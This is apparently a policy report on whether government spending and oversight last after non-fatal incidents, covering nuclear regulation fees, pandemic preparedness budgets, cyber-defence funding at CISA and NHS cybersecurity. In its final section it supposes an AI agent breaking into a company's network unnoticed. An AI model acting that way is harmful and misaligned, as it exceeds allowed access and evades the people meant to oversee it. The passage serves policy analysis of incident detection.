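A regulator funded by fees may come to treat the companies that pay them as customers. The risk is greatest when a company can choose its regulator or withhold payment, and reactor owners can do neither. But they can press Congress for lower fees. A 2019 law capped the annual fee for each operating reactor, which limits how much the NRC can collect from the remaining plants when others close.

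The Energy Innovation Reform Project warns that current efforts to speed up the NRC could damage public confidence in its independence. But it also notes that calls for change have come from the agency's own staff, Congress and outside critics, and only occasionally from the industry. The NRC would therefore face some of this pressure even if it charged no fees.

Tax funding doesn't guarantee that a regulator will be independent of the industry it oversees, either. The FAA draws most of its money from a trust fund, yet Homendy describes controllers at National Airport who were under pressure to handle more traffic and had come to regard "make it work" as routine. The FAA both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety, and the separate oversight office it created in 2004 didn't solve the problem. Combining the two roles may compromise a regulator more than the source of its money does.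 Fees add a financial motive to weaken oversight, because a company that pays for its own inspection saves money whenever Congress funds fewer inspectors.

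## Health scares with few deaths and the budgets that followed

Epidemic preparedness has no industry that could fund it through fees, as reactor owners fund nuclear regulation. It depends on taxes, and often on emergency money that legislators approve while an outbreak is in the news. Health officials call the result a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during a scare and then let the effort lapse until the next one.

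### What the cycle predicts

*From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* is a 2017 report by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, for which the World Bank supplied the staff. In it, the group's chairman, Peter Sands, blames fading memory for the neglect of preparedness. He writes that preparedness also competes badly for money because "the mark of success is that nothing happens". Cost is a weaker excuse, since the group estimated that a country with a working health system could improve its preparedness for less than $1 per person a year.

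The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Bank and the World Health Organization set up in 2018, made the same diagnosis in *A World at Risk*, published a few months before Covid-19 appeared. The World Economic Forum's *How much will it cost to prepare the world* (2021) adds that earlier scares led to "meaningful action" before attention moved on. Covid-19 may not have ended the cycle. By mid-2025 the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare, had pledges for only half of its $2 billion goal, according to The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025). Two-thirds of the pledged money was due from the United States and might never arrive.

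"Neglect" can mean that a budget returns to its original level or that it settles between that level and the peak, and which meaning applies is rarely clear from the reports. Sands also claims that a government with direct experience of an epidemic needs no convincing. If he is right, countries where people died should be better at keeping their reforms than countries that only had a scare.

### The swine flu epidemic that never came

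In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that more than 200 other soldiers had caught it. Nobody knew how likely a pandemic was, but vaccines take months to make. David Sencer, who ran the federal public health agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Ford agreed, and Congress provided $135 million in April.

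Insurers then refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, and a bill to make the government liable instead made little progress. That summer an unexplained pneumonia, later named Legionnaires' disease, killed more than two dozen people linked to a convention in Philadelphia. The outbreak revived support for the bill, and Congress passed it within days, although laboratories had already ruled out swine flu as the cause.

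Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. But some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary and occasionally fatal. Later studies estimated roughly one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations. The government stopped the campaign in December, and Sencer lost his job a few weeks later.

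Fishman and Klunover's model, in which uncertainty protects a politician who acts, fits this outcome fairly well, because in 1976 everyone could see that no epidemic had come. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's review for the next administration, criticised officials for deciding to make the vaccine and deciding to use it at the same time, without setting a point at which to reconsider. Officials could have avoided most of the harm by storing the doses and waiting for a second outbreak.

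The campaign is a poor example of panic followed by neglect. Congress funded it as a one-time effort, so there was no larger yearly budget to maintain afterwards, and it ended because it had hurt people.

### SARS in Canada, MERS in South Korea

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. The United States had eight confirmed cases and no deaths. In Canada, 44 people died, most of them in and around Toronto, where the disease spread through hospitals. A federal committee led by David Naylor, a medical dean, found that governments had shared information badly and that nobody was clearly in charge. Canada created a national public health agency in 2004 and gave it its own statute in 2006.

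The agency survived, but one of its most useful parts declined. In late 2002, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a small team of analysts with software that scans news in several languages, had picked up reports of an unusual illness in southern China, months before SARS was widely known. *The Globe and Mail*, a Toronto newspaper, reported in 2020 that managers had moved analysts towards domestic work and required senior approval for international alerts. The network sent none between May 2019 and August 2020, even though its analysts noticed the first reports from Wuhan and colleagues inside government received them.

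Managers could weaken the network without a vote in Parliament. The episode also counts against Sands's claim, since Canada had as much direct experience of SARS as any Western country.

South Korea appears to support him. In 2015 a traveller brought home Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a related disease, and 186 people fell ill, of whom 38 died. The government at first refused to name the hospitals where people were catching it. Public anger was intense, and the reforms that followed dealt with particular failures:

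- The law now obliged officials to publish where infected people had been, and let investigators use phone and payment records to find out.
- Regulators could approve a new diagnostic test within days during an emergency.
- The head of the disease control agency rose to the rank of vice-minister, and the agency hired more full-time investigators, having relied heavily on doctors doing military service.

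These powers were still in place in early 2020, when South Korea approved a Covid-19 test about two weeks after its first case. Later that year the agency became independent of the health ministry.

South Korea and Canada had similar death tolls, so deaths alone cannot explain why their reforms fared differently. The comparison is also limited because South Korea's reforms had to last less than five years before the next emergency, while Canada's had to last almost seventeen. Nobody knows how much South Korean officials would have let their reforms decay by 2032, after a similar interval.

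South Korea had only three probable cases of SARS and no deaths, but it still founded its disease control agency in January 2004, partly in response. Judged by whether the agency lasted, this is one of the better records of any non-fatal incident. But the agency's lack of powers and staff was exposed only later, when it handled the deadly MERS outbreak badly.

### Emergency money for bird flu and Ebola

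In November 2005 President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. The H5N1 bird flu virus had by then killed about 70 people, all in Asia, and had infected nobody in the United States. Congress provided about $6.1 billion in two emergency supplementals. Hurricane Katrina had struck two months before the request and made unpreparedness look politically dangerous, which probably helped secure the money.

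Most of the money bought vaccines, antiviral drugs and the means to make more of them. About $600 million went to state and local health departments for planning, and Congress did not renew that funding when it ran out. The measures that lasted were largely those Congress wrote into law in 2006. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act put the Department of Health and Human Services in charge of the federal medical response (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It also required a new national strategy every four years and renewed the main preparedness grants to states and hospitals. The act created BARDA, an office that pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies. BARDA received $1.05 billion for fiscal 2026.

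Ebola prompted a similar burst of funding. A man who had flown from Liberia to Dallas died of the disease in October 2014, and two of his nurses caught it and recovered. American hospitals treated 11 Ebola patients, two of whom died. In West Africa, the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money in December 2014, most of it for work abroad, though some paid for a network of American hospitals equipped to treat Ebola.

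A weakness of supplemental funding is that it can be diverted to the next emergency, as happened with this money. When the Zika virus arrived in 2016 and Congress delayed its response, the Obama administration moved about $510 million of unspent Ebola funds to Zika. The CDC also took about $44 million from the regular preparedness grants to states.

Congress later created a standing reserve that the CDC can use immediately. The reserve received $25 million in new funding in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). Each year's amount is less than 0.5% of the Ebola supplemental. The reserve may cover a few weeks while legislators negotiate, but they would still have to decide whether to provide more.

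### Twenty-five years of preparedness grants

Two American grant programmes have run long enough to measure. Public Health Emergency Preparedness supports state and local health departments, and the Hospital Preparedness Program supports groups of hospitals and emergency services. Both grew out of the attacks of September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, and the anthrax letters that followed, which killed five. Because these attacks were deadly, the grants should, if anything, have lasted better than money that followed a harmless scare.

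The figures below are in millions of dollars. Real values are adjusted for consumer price inflation, which is assumed to be 3% a year after 2024. The 2026 and 2027 figures come from *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026), an analysis by NACCHO, the association of American local health departments.

| Fiscal year | State grants | In 2024 prices | Hospital grants | In 2024 prices |
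|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 940 | 1,640 | 135 | 235 |
| 2004 | 918 | 1,525 | 515 | 855 |
| 2010 | 761 | 1,095 | 426 | 615 |
| 2014 | 640 | 850 | 255 | 340 |
| 2019 | 675 | 830 | 265 | 325 |
| 2024 | 735 | 735 | 305 | 305 |
| 2026 | 735 | 695 | 307 | 290 |
| 2027, House bill | 750 | 685 | 70 | 65 |
| 2027, president's request | 350 | 320 | 0 | 0 |

Before the attacks, the CDC gave states roughly $50 million a year for this work, or $90 million in 2024 prices. Taking 2002 as the peak, the share of the state increase still in place in 2026 is:

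(695 − 90) ÷ (1,640 − 90) = 39%

The share was 93% in 2004, 65% in 2010 and 49% in 2014. An error in the baseline would matter little, because even a baseline of zero gives 42% for 2026. Without the correction for inflation, the result would be 77%, which would make the programme look almost intact.

The state grants therefore comfortably pass the test for sustained investment, but they have slowly lost most of what they gained. Congress cut the cash amount by about a third between 2002 and 2014 and later restored some of it. If Congress had kept the grants at $940 million a year, inflation would still have removed 46% of their value by 2026. The decline resembles neglect more than deliberate reversal, since inflation reduces the value of the grants without a vote.

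An older estimate is consistent with this. *Nation's Chronic Lack of Investment in Public Health*, a 2022 PR Newswire release from the campaign group Trust for America's Health, estimated that preparedness funding had fallen since 2002 by just over a fifth before inflation and about half after it, though it appears to count a broader budget line.

Ebola did not visibly increase the regular state grants, which were slightly smaller in real terms in 2019 than in 2014, despite the $5.4 billion supplemental in between. More surprisingly, Covid-19 hardly changed the trend, even though it killed more than a million Americans. The state grants rose by only 9% in cash from 2019 to 2024, while prices rose by 23%. The Congressional Research Service reports that the CDC's core budget as a whole grew faster, by 9.0% in fiscal 2022 and 11.2% in 2023, before levelling off. Covid-19 led to enormous emergency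 spending, but Congress did not restore the ordinary preparedness grants.

The hospital grants are in more danger. Infection Control Today's *The Chopping Block* (2025) reported that the Trump administration proposed to abolish them for fiscal 2026. Congress refused, in a bipartisan agreement that Van de Vate (2026) describes as rejecting large health cuts generally. The administration proposed abolition again for 2027, and the House committee's bill would cut the budget line from $307 million to $70 million and end the formula grants, which pay for most of the programme. ASPR (2026), the federal office that runs the programme, had announced $240 million in grants for the year from July 2026.

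The same House bill would add $60 million to the national stockpile of drugs and supplies, $30 million to a fund that buys medicines against biological and chemical attack, and $10 million to BARDA. Business interests are at best part of the explanation. Manufacturers defend those programmes, but the bill would also give $15 million more to state health departments, which sell nothing to the government. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own health bill on 16 November, and the two chambers still have to agree.

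### Full budgets and missing staff

Trust for America's Health reported in *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) that Congress kept the CDC's funding at about $9.1 billion in 2026, but that the agency's workforce fell by about 3,600, or 28%, between the end of fiscal 2024 and May 2026. Michelle Taylor, who runs Baltimore's health department, told the group that a line in a funding document no longer means the money will stay there.

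Grant payments became less dependable too. By May 2026 the administration had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 law by making the amounts in the accompanying funding tables legally binding on the CDC. It also told the health department to keep enough staff for its legal duties and to give three days' notice before ending a grant.

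The staffing clause doesn't specify a number, and three days is little time to save a programme. Still, these provisions are an unusual admission that voting the money was no longer enough, and they give legislators a specific breach to cite, much as the asteroid law's 90% target did.

### Bird flu in American cattle

In March 2024 laboratories found H5N1 in American dairy cows. It spread to more than 1,000 herds, and about 70 people had caught it by early 2025, most of them farm workers with mild symptoms. One person died, in Louisiana, after contact with infected birds, so this is probably as close to a purely non-fatal incident as an outbreak will come.

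The Biden administration used money it already had. The agriculture department drew on emergency funds for testing and payments to farmers, and in January 2025 the health department announced $306 million for monitoring and preparedness, including support for hospitals and states. The health department also promised Moderna about $590 million to develop a vaccine against pandemic flu, on top of $176 million awarded the previous summer.

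Little of this continued after the change of government. The Trump administration cancelled the Moderna awards in May 2025, and the CDC closed its emergency response in July, citing the lack of new human cases. Trust for America's Health's *Ready or Not 2026* (2026) nonetheless lists continued H5N1 activity among the threats the country faced in 2025. Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025) reported that hospital preparedness money due in July mostly reached states in late September, although outgoing officials had wanted it distributed quickly because of bird flu.

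Some regular budget lines did better. According to NACCHO, the CDC's flu planning money stayed at $231 million in fiscal 2026, and the president's request for 2027 and the House bill would both keep it there. The CDC's budget for new diseases and those that spread from animals rose from $760 million in 2025 to $781 million in 2026, and the House would raise it to $883 million. The president requested $928 million, though part of that increase comes from moving other programmes into the line.

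Bird flu may have contributed to these increases, but so may measles and other outbreaks, and the budget figures don't separate their effects. In February 2025, when eggs were scarce and expensive, the agriculture department announced a plan of up to $1 billion that included $400 million in relief for poultry farmers who had lost birds and $500 million to keep the virus off farms. But efforts to prevent a human pandemic, which had no victims yet and had not drawn complaints from shoppers, lost their funding.

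### Purchases that need no repeating

A budget can fall for reasons other than neglect. A government that has just bought a laboratory, for example, doesn't need to buy another the next year. Suppose an agency spends $100 million in the first year after a scare, including $60 million on equipment that lasts ten years. After that, it needs $40 million a year for staff and running costs and about $6 million a year to replace equipment. Its budget could therefore drop to $46 million without reducing its capacity.

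This defence works fairly well for the 2005 flu plan, since most of the money went to stockpiles and vaccine factories. It is incomplete even there, because antiviral drugs expire and a factory may close or switch to other products if nobody pays to keep it ready.

This argument works less well for the state grants. They have fallen to 42% of their 2002 value, so capacity would be unharmed only if more than half of the original grant had gone on things that never needed replacing. In that case the need should have dropped after the first year or two, but Congress was still providing nearly the full amount in 2004. *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives a better idea of where the money goes. During Covid-19, states used the grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and salaries. They must also complete 34 activities over each five-year award, such as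 training staff and rehearsing for an outbreak. Most of these costs recur every year.

Staffing evidence supports the same conclusion. *Public Health Infrastructure 2025* (Trust for America's Health, 2025) puts the shortage of state and local public health workers before Covid-19 at about 80,000. Falling federal grants explain only part of that shortage, because many departments had lost staff after the 2008 recession, when states and cities cut their own budgets.

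The objection still holds in one respect, because nobody can say how much preparedness the lost money would have bought. The federal government has a reliable record of spending well over $15 billion on state grants over more than twenty years, but no comparable record of what the money achieved. The health department has defined 15 capabilities that a state's public health system should have, such as large-scale testing for a new pathogen, but the GAO found that the department does not collect or analyse information on whether states have them. A state could have become more efficient and kept its capabilities on a smaller grant, or it could have spent the full grant and still be unprepared.

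### Laboratory accidents and the research pause

Three American laboratory incidents in 2014 made nobody ill and led to a change in rules but no new budget. In June the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had failed to kill anthrax bacteria before passing them to colleagues, possibly exposing dozens of staff. In July a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. Days later the CDC admitted it had accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory.

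In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. None of the three accidents had involved such an experiment. Scientists had been arguing about this research since 2011, when two teams made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, so critics had a proposal ready when the accidents drew attention to laboratory safety. This broadly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

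The government resumed funding in December 2017, after a three-year pause, but required an extra health department review for the riskiest projects. Few projects went through that review, and critics argued that its definitions exempted too much research. A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was to take effect a year later. The day before it did, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous experiments until they had. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

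The share-in-place measure does not apply here, because no budget rose. Restricting grants cost the government almost nothing, so it was easy to do quickly. A later administration could reverse or replace the policy just as easily, because Congress had never put it into law. The rules also covered little beyond federally funded research. Covid-19 and the dispute over whether it came from a laboratory probably did more than the 2014 accidents to maintain attention to the subject.

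Even so, the pause seems to have gone further than most responses to biological near misses. *OSINT BioGovernance Tool*, by Klycheva, James and colleagues, traces 21 biosecurity events from 1967 to 2026 and finds that most responses stalled after some authority had taken up the matter but before anyone issued a binding rule. The team built the dataset largely over a weekend, used an AI model to help estimate scores and acknowledged that it lacked deep expertise in biosecurity, so the pattern is little more than a suggestion to test.

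## Cyber incidents and public spending on cyber defence

Like the American laboratory accidents of 2014, most cyberattacks leave nobody ill or injured. Victims often don't disclose them, and investigators may need months to identify the attacker. These features make computer security the closest precedent for AI, and its record of government responses goes back to 1988.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It destroyed no files, but so many copies ran at once that computers became unusable. It reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then connected, by the usual estimate. Administrators who had worked out a fix struggled to share it because many sites had cut themselves off from the network.

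DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for much of the network's development. Within weeks it funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of attacks and warn other users. The centre, now called the CERT Coordination Center, has received federal money for more than 35 years, first from the Pentagon and later from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) as well.

The centre belonged to an institute that the Defense Department already funded through long contracts, so nobody had to defend it as a separate line in the budget. Companies had little reason to oppose it because it could advise but not give orders. No such centre existed before the worm, so its survival easily passes the three-year test for sustained investment. It is less clear how much the centre grew, because its yearly budget is hard to separate from the institute's.

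### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to a network-management program made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The attackers then went deeper into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, and went unnoticed for months. The public learned of the attack in December 2020 because FireEye, a security firm that had found the intruders in its own systems, chose to disclose it.

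On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down its pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, as a precaution after criminals encrypted the company's business computers. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Pumping resumed after five days, but by then drivers were queuing for petrol across the Southeast and many stations had run out.

| | SolarWinds | Colonial Pipeline |
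|---|---|---|
| What the public noticed | Almost nothing | Fuel queues and empty stations |
| Extent of the breach | Months inside nine federal agencies | Business computers of one company |
| Orders and rules | Executive order on federal cybersecurity after five months, including a review board | First compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines after three weeks |
| New money | $650 million in emergency funds after three months | No comparable sum |

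SolarWinds, the more serious breach, led to more funding than Colonial Pipeline. The emergency funds went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that defends civilian federal networks and advises companies and local governments. President Biden's team cited SolarWinds when it asked for the money in January 2021, and Congress approved it in March, two months before the Colonial Pipeline attack caused fuel queues. Colonial Pipeline led to less funding despite being more visible, which suggests that visibility does not decide how much a government spends.

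The visibility of the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in May 2021 better explains how quickly pipeline rules appeared. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, had relied on voluntary guidelines, and its pipeline office had only one full-time employee in 2014. Twenty days after the shutdown, TSA ordered the most important pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 12 hours. A second order in July required specific defences. But these orders expire unless TSA renews them, and it did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

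Who owned the damaged systems may explain the government's response better than the incident's visibility or severity. Federal agencies were among the victims of SolarWinds, so the government spent money on its own networks and instructed its own staff. Colonial was a private company, and the government required the industry to pay for its own protection. DARPA's quick response to the 1988 worm also fits, because the worm attacked a network DARPA had helped build.

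Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group, broke into the networks of at least nine American telecommunications companies without their customers noticing. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership. Although the breach was severe, it led to neither a large cyber defence budget nor a lasting rule, though the rule might have survived had the election gone differently.

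The effects of SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline are also hard to separate. The incidents came to light five months apart, and Biden, the new president, wanted to act on cybersecurity anyway. He signed the executive order on the day the pipeline restarted, but officials had been drafting it since the winter. Some reforms predate the disclosure of either incident. Congress passed the bill creating a National Cyber Director, who coordinates policy from the White House, two days before the SolarWinds attack became public.

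### CISA's budget and staff

In the table below, the budgets from 2025 onwards and all staff numbers come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The earlier budgets are the amounts Congress enacted. Real values are based on an assumed inflation rate of 3% a year after 2024. The budgets exclude one-off emergency money such as the $650 million.

| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | In 2024 prices | Share of increase still in place | Staff at end of year |
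|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (baseline) | 2,016 | 2,443 | – | 2,102 |
| 2023 (peak) | 2,907 | 2,993 | 100% | 3,155 |
| 2024 | 2,873 | 2,873 | 78% | 3,395 |
| 2025 | 2,873 | 2,789 | 63% | 3,178 |
| 2026 | 2,605 | 2,456 | 2% | 2,285 (March) |
| 2027, president's request | 2,487 | 2,276 | −30% | – |

For 2026 the calculation is:

(2,456 − 2,443) ÷ (2,993 − 2,443) = 2%

The regular budget is therefore back to its level before SolarWinds. Assuming 2% annual inflation instead of 3% would raise the result to 11%, which is still a small remainder. Without an inflation correction, the result would be 66%. The baseline is reasonable because the White House had planned no growth, requesting only about $1.8 billion in early 2020 for the following year.

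CISA's staff also grew by almost 1,300 between 2020 and 2024, then shrank by 1,110 by March 2026, leaving 14% of the increase. Most of the recorded fall came after September 2025, probably because many employees who had accepted offers to resign stayed on the payroll until then. The Congressional Research Service warns that the government changed its system for reporting staff numbers in 2025, so small changes in the figures may not be real.

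### Erosion and deliberate cuts

CISA lost its gains in two stages. From 2023 to 2025, Congress held the agency's cash budget almost level while prices rose. If it had done the same in 2026, 48% of the gains would have remained. Inflation and one small cut therefore account for 52 percentage points of the loss, and the 2026 cut accounts for the other 46.

The first stage looks similar to the slow decline in the public health grants, though falling attention may not be the only cause. Some House Republicans were already trying to cut CISA in 2023 because of its work with technology companies on false claims about elections.

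The second stage was a political decision. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025), in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*, reported a plan to cut about 1,300 people from CISA at a time when the White House was still angry about what it saw as the suppression of conservative views. A year later, the White House budget office said its 2027 proposal would end "weaponization and waste", according to AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*. Cyberattacks were still getting attention when the cuts began, as Salt Typhoon had been in the news all winter.

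But anger about election work can't explain the whole reduction. The election security programme that the 2027 request would abolish has only 14 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. The same request would also cut the team that tests the defences of power companies, water utilities and similar organisations, which would then run perhaps 240 fewer tests, a fall of about 60%. The administration was also shrinking much of the civil service. Between September 2024 and March 2026, CISA lost 33% of its staff, while the DHS science directorate lost 25% and the disaster agency FEMA lost 13%.

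Congress resisted some of this. The administration asked to cut CISA's budget by $495 million for 2026, and a House panel proposed a cut of $134 million, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The final cut was $268 million, a little over half of what the administration wanted. Nextgov/FCW reported in *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) that lawmakers also wrote that they expected CISA to use part of its money to expand its workforce. They had put a similar clause in the law that funds the CDC.

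CISA has since tried to rebuild. Greig reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026) that its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire 300 people. DiMolfetta reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026) that about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance in September. If all of them joined and nobody left, CISA would still be about 860 people short of its 2024 level.

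The request for 2027 shows how much the choice of baseline can change a headline:

- The White House's summary describes a cut of $707 million.
- Another budget document suggests $361 million, according to CyberScoop, which thinks the two may start from different baselines.
- Cybersecurity Dive gives $386 million, which is the difference from 2025.
- Compared with the amount Congress enacted for 2026, the cut is $118 million.
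- Compared with the administration's own request for 2026, the new request is an increase of $109 million.

The 2026 DHS budget became law on 30 April, almost four weeks after the White House published its 2027 request, so the officials who wrote the request had no final 2026 figure to work from.

ProPublica's *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) warned that the request could lead to 900 more layoffs. The request would eliminate 867 funded positions and leave 2,865, but CISA had only 2,285 employees in March. It could therefore accept the cut and still hire 580 people, although employees in the programmes due to close might lose their jobs. The cuts include 223 positions that had already lost their purpose, in a chemical plant inspection programme whose legal authority Congress allowed to lapse in 2023.

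### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The institutions that the US government created after SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline were harder to keep than to announce. Biden's May 2021 order called for a Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modelled on the NTSB, the transport accident investigator. DHS set up the board in February 2022 with members from government and industry. CISA managed and funded it, according to MeriTalk.

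Biden ordered the board to examine SolarWinds first, but the board never did. It started with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, then reviewed a gang of young hackers called Lapsus$ and a Chinese break-in to email accounts that Microsoft hosted. In its report on the break-in, published in 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, but its willingness to blame one of the government's largest suppliers showed some independence.

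On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The memo's stated reason was "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The dismissals interrupted the board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon, but they are weak evidence of hostility to the board because they applied to every DHS advisory committee.

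In May 2025, four Democratic senators wrote to DHS asking it to restore the Cyber Safety Review Board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). The board's future was still undecided in September, according to *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025). The 2027 budget request would remove the CISA staff who had worked with advisory councils. Cybersecurity Dive describes those councils as now closed.

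The NTSB would be much harder to stop with a memo, because Congress established it by law as an independent agency with its own budget and the power to demand evidence. DHS asked Congress in 2023 to put the cyber board into law too, but Congress did not act, so a single memo was enough to remove all its members. The board cost very little, which suggests that low cost does not protect an institution with no statute and few organised supporters. The aviation reporting system was also cheap, but pilots benefited from it personally and defended it. Companies that had suffered a breach had little reason to want the cyber board back.

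### The incident-reporting law

The United States might not have learned of the SolarWinds breach in December 2020 if FireEye had not disclosed it. A duty to report would make the government less dependent on voluntary disclosure. Members of Congress tried to add one to the annual defence bill in 2021, but negotiators dropped it. It became law in March 2022 as the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline and adds that fear of Russian attacks made it more urgent. Kingdon's model would predict this sequence, in which a recently dropped proposal passed once a new event made the problem pressing.

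The law left the details to CISA. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But these duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Congress gave CISA about three and a half years to issue the rule, so most companies would have had no duty to report until late 2025 even if CISA had met every deadline.

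CISA published a draft reporting rule in April 2024 that would have covered more than 300,000 organisations. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less work and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and a DHS shutdown disrupted its schedule further. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, five and a half years after the pipeline shut down. For now, federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, but CISA can only encourage most other organisations to do so.

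Writing one rule for 16 different industries is slow work, and the affected companies had good reason to keep commenting after journalists had moved on. Staff losses at CISA may also have contributed to the delay. Lost attention and a decision to abandon the law are weaker explanations, since nobody repealed the duty to report and CISA improved its voluntary reporting form in November 2026. So far, though, the law has not changed what companies must report.

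The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. It expired in September 2025, and Congress later renewed it retroactively for one year, according to Brown, a lawyer at Wiley Rein. The stopgap budget of September 2026 then extended it only to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). These expiry dates have mainly given companies a reason to doubt that their protection will last, although an expiry date can also force legislators to review a law.

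These reversals are part of a wider pattern. CSC 2.0 (2025), which continues the work of a cybersecurity commission that Congress created, tracks how many of the commission's recommendations the government has carried out. In 2025 nearly a quarter of those it had rated as fully implemented lost that rating, the first substantial reversal since the tracking began. The group has an interest in the result because it is judging progress on its own proposals, but it reported gains in earlier years, which makes the drop harder to dismiss.

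### British hospitals after WannaCry

Britain's experience was different, partly because the state runs most of the hospitals. On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry program spread around the world through computers with out-of-date copies of Windows, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and other services, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Deaths at the infected hospitals did not measurably rise.

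WannaCry was also a near miss. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed an unregistered web address in its code and registered it to track the infection. He did not know that this would stop the program from spreading. Without that luck, many more hospitals could have lost access to their systems.

The government later estimated that the 2017 WannaCry attack cost the NHS £92 million, mostly for repairing computer systems afterwards. All 200 trusts that inspectors had checked by early 2018 had failed the required security standard. The government spent about £60 million on urgent weaknesses and promised another £150 million over three years, some of it for newer software and a national monitoring service. That promise amounted to £50 million a year, less than 0.05% of the NHS budget in England.

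Funding continued beyond three years, and in 2023 the government published a cybersecurity strategy for health and social care that runs to 2030. But later spending is spread across general technology budgets, so it is impossible to calculate what share of the increase remains. As with SolarWinds, the government paid to protect systems it was responsible for, which was probably easier to justify than subsidising private companies.

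Within a year of WannaCry, Britain also began requiring large hospitals and other essential services to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The duty, which took effect in May 2018, came from a directive that the European Union had adopted in July 2016, with a deadline for its members, then including Britain, to apply it. The attack therefore did not create the duty, though it may have made hospitals take it more seriously. Under the EU deadline, Britain had a reporting duty in force less than two years after the directive was adopted, while the American law had not produced one after more than four years.

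The British reporting duty applied mainly to incidents that seriously interrupted a service. An intruder who read files for months without interrupting the service, as in the SolarWinds attack, might never have triggered a report. Many suppliers were also outside the rules. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for London hospitals, and the resulting delays contributed to a patient's death. The government introduced a bill in November 2025 to bring important suppliers under the rules and to require reports of incidents that could cause serious disruption, even if they have not yet done so.

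## Why AI incidents are hard to see and hard to trace to a cause

People noticed the Morris worm in 1988 because it disabled thousands of computers. A company may not notice when an AI agent breaks into its network, and the agent's developer may prefer not to disclose the break-in. Even when everyone knows what happened, people can disagree about whether to blame the AI or the people who deployed it. A government has little reason to spend money on oversight until someone has established what happened and who or what was responsible.

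### Six steps from an incident to a reason to pay

Before an AI incident can give a government a reason to pay for oversight, someone has to detect it and disclose it outside the organisation where it happened. Journalists or legislators have to notice it and attribute it to AI rather than to an ordinary hacker or a software fault. Investigators then have to trace it to a cause that public policy can address, and politicians have to accept that dealing with this cause is the state's job and not only the company's.

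The percentages below are invented. Each one is the share of incidents that pass a step after passing all the earlier ones.

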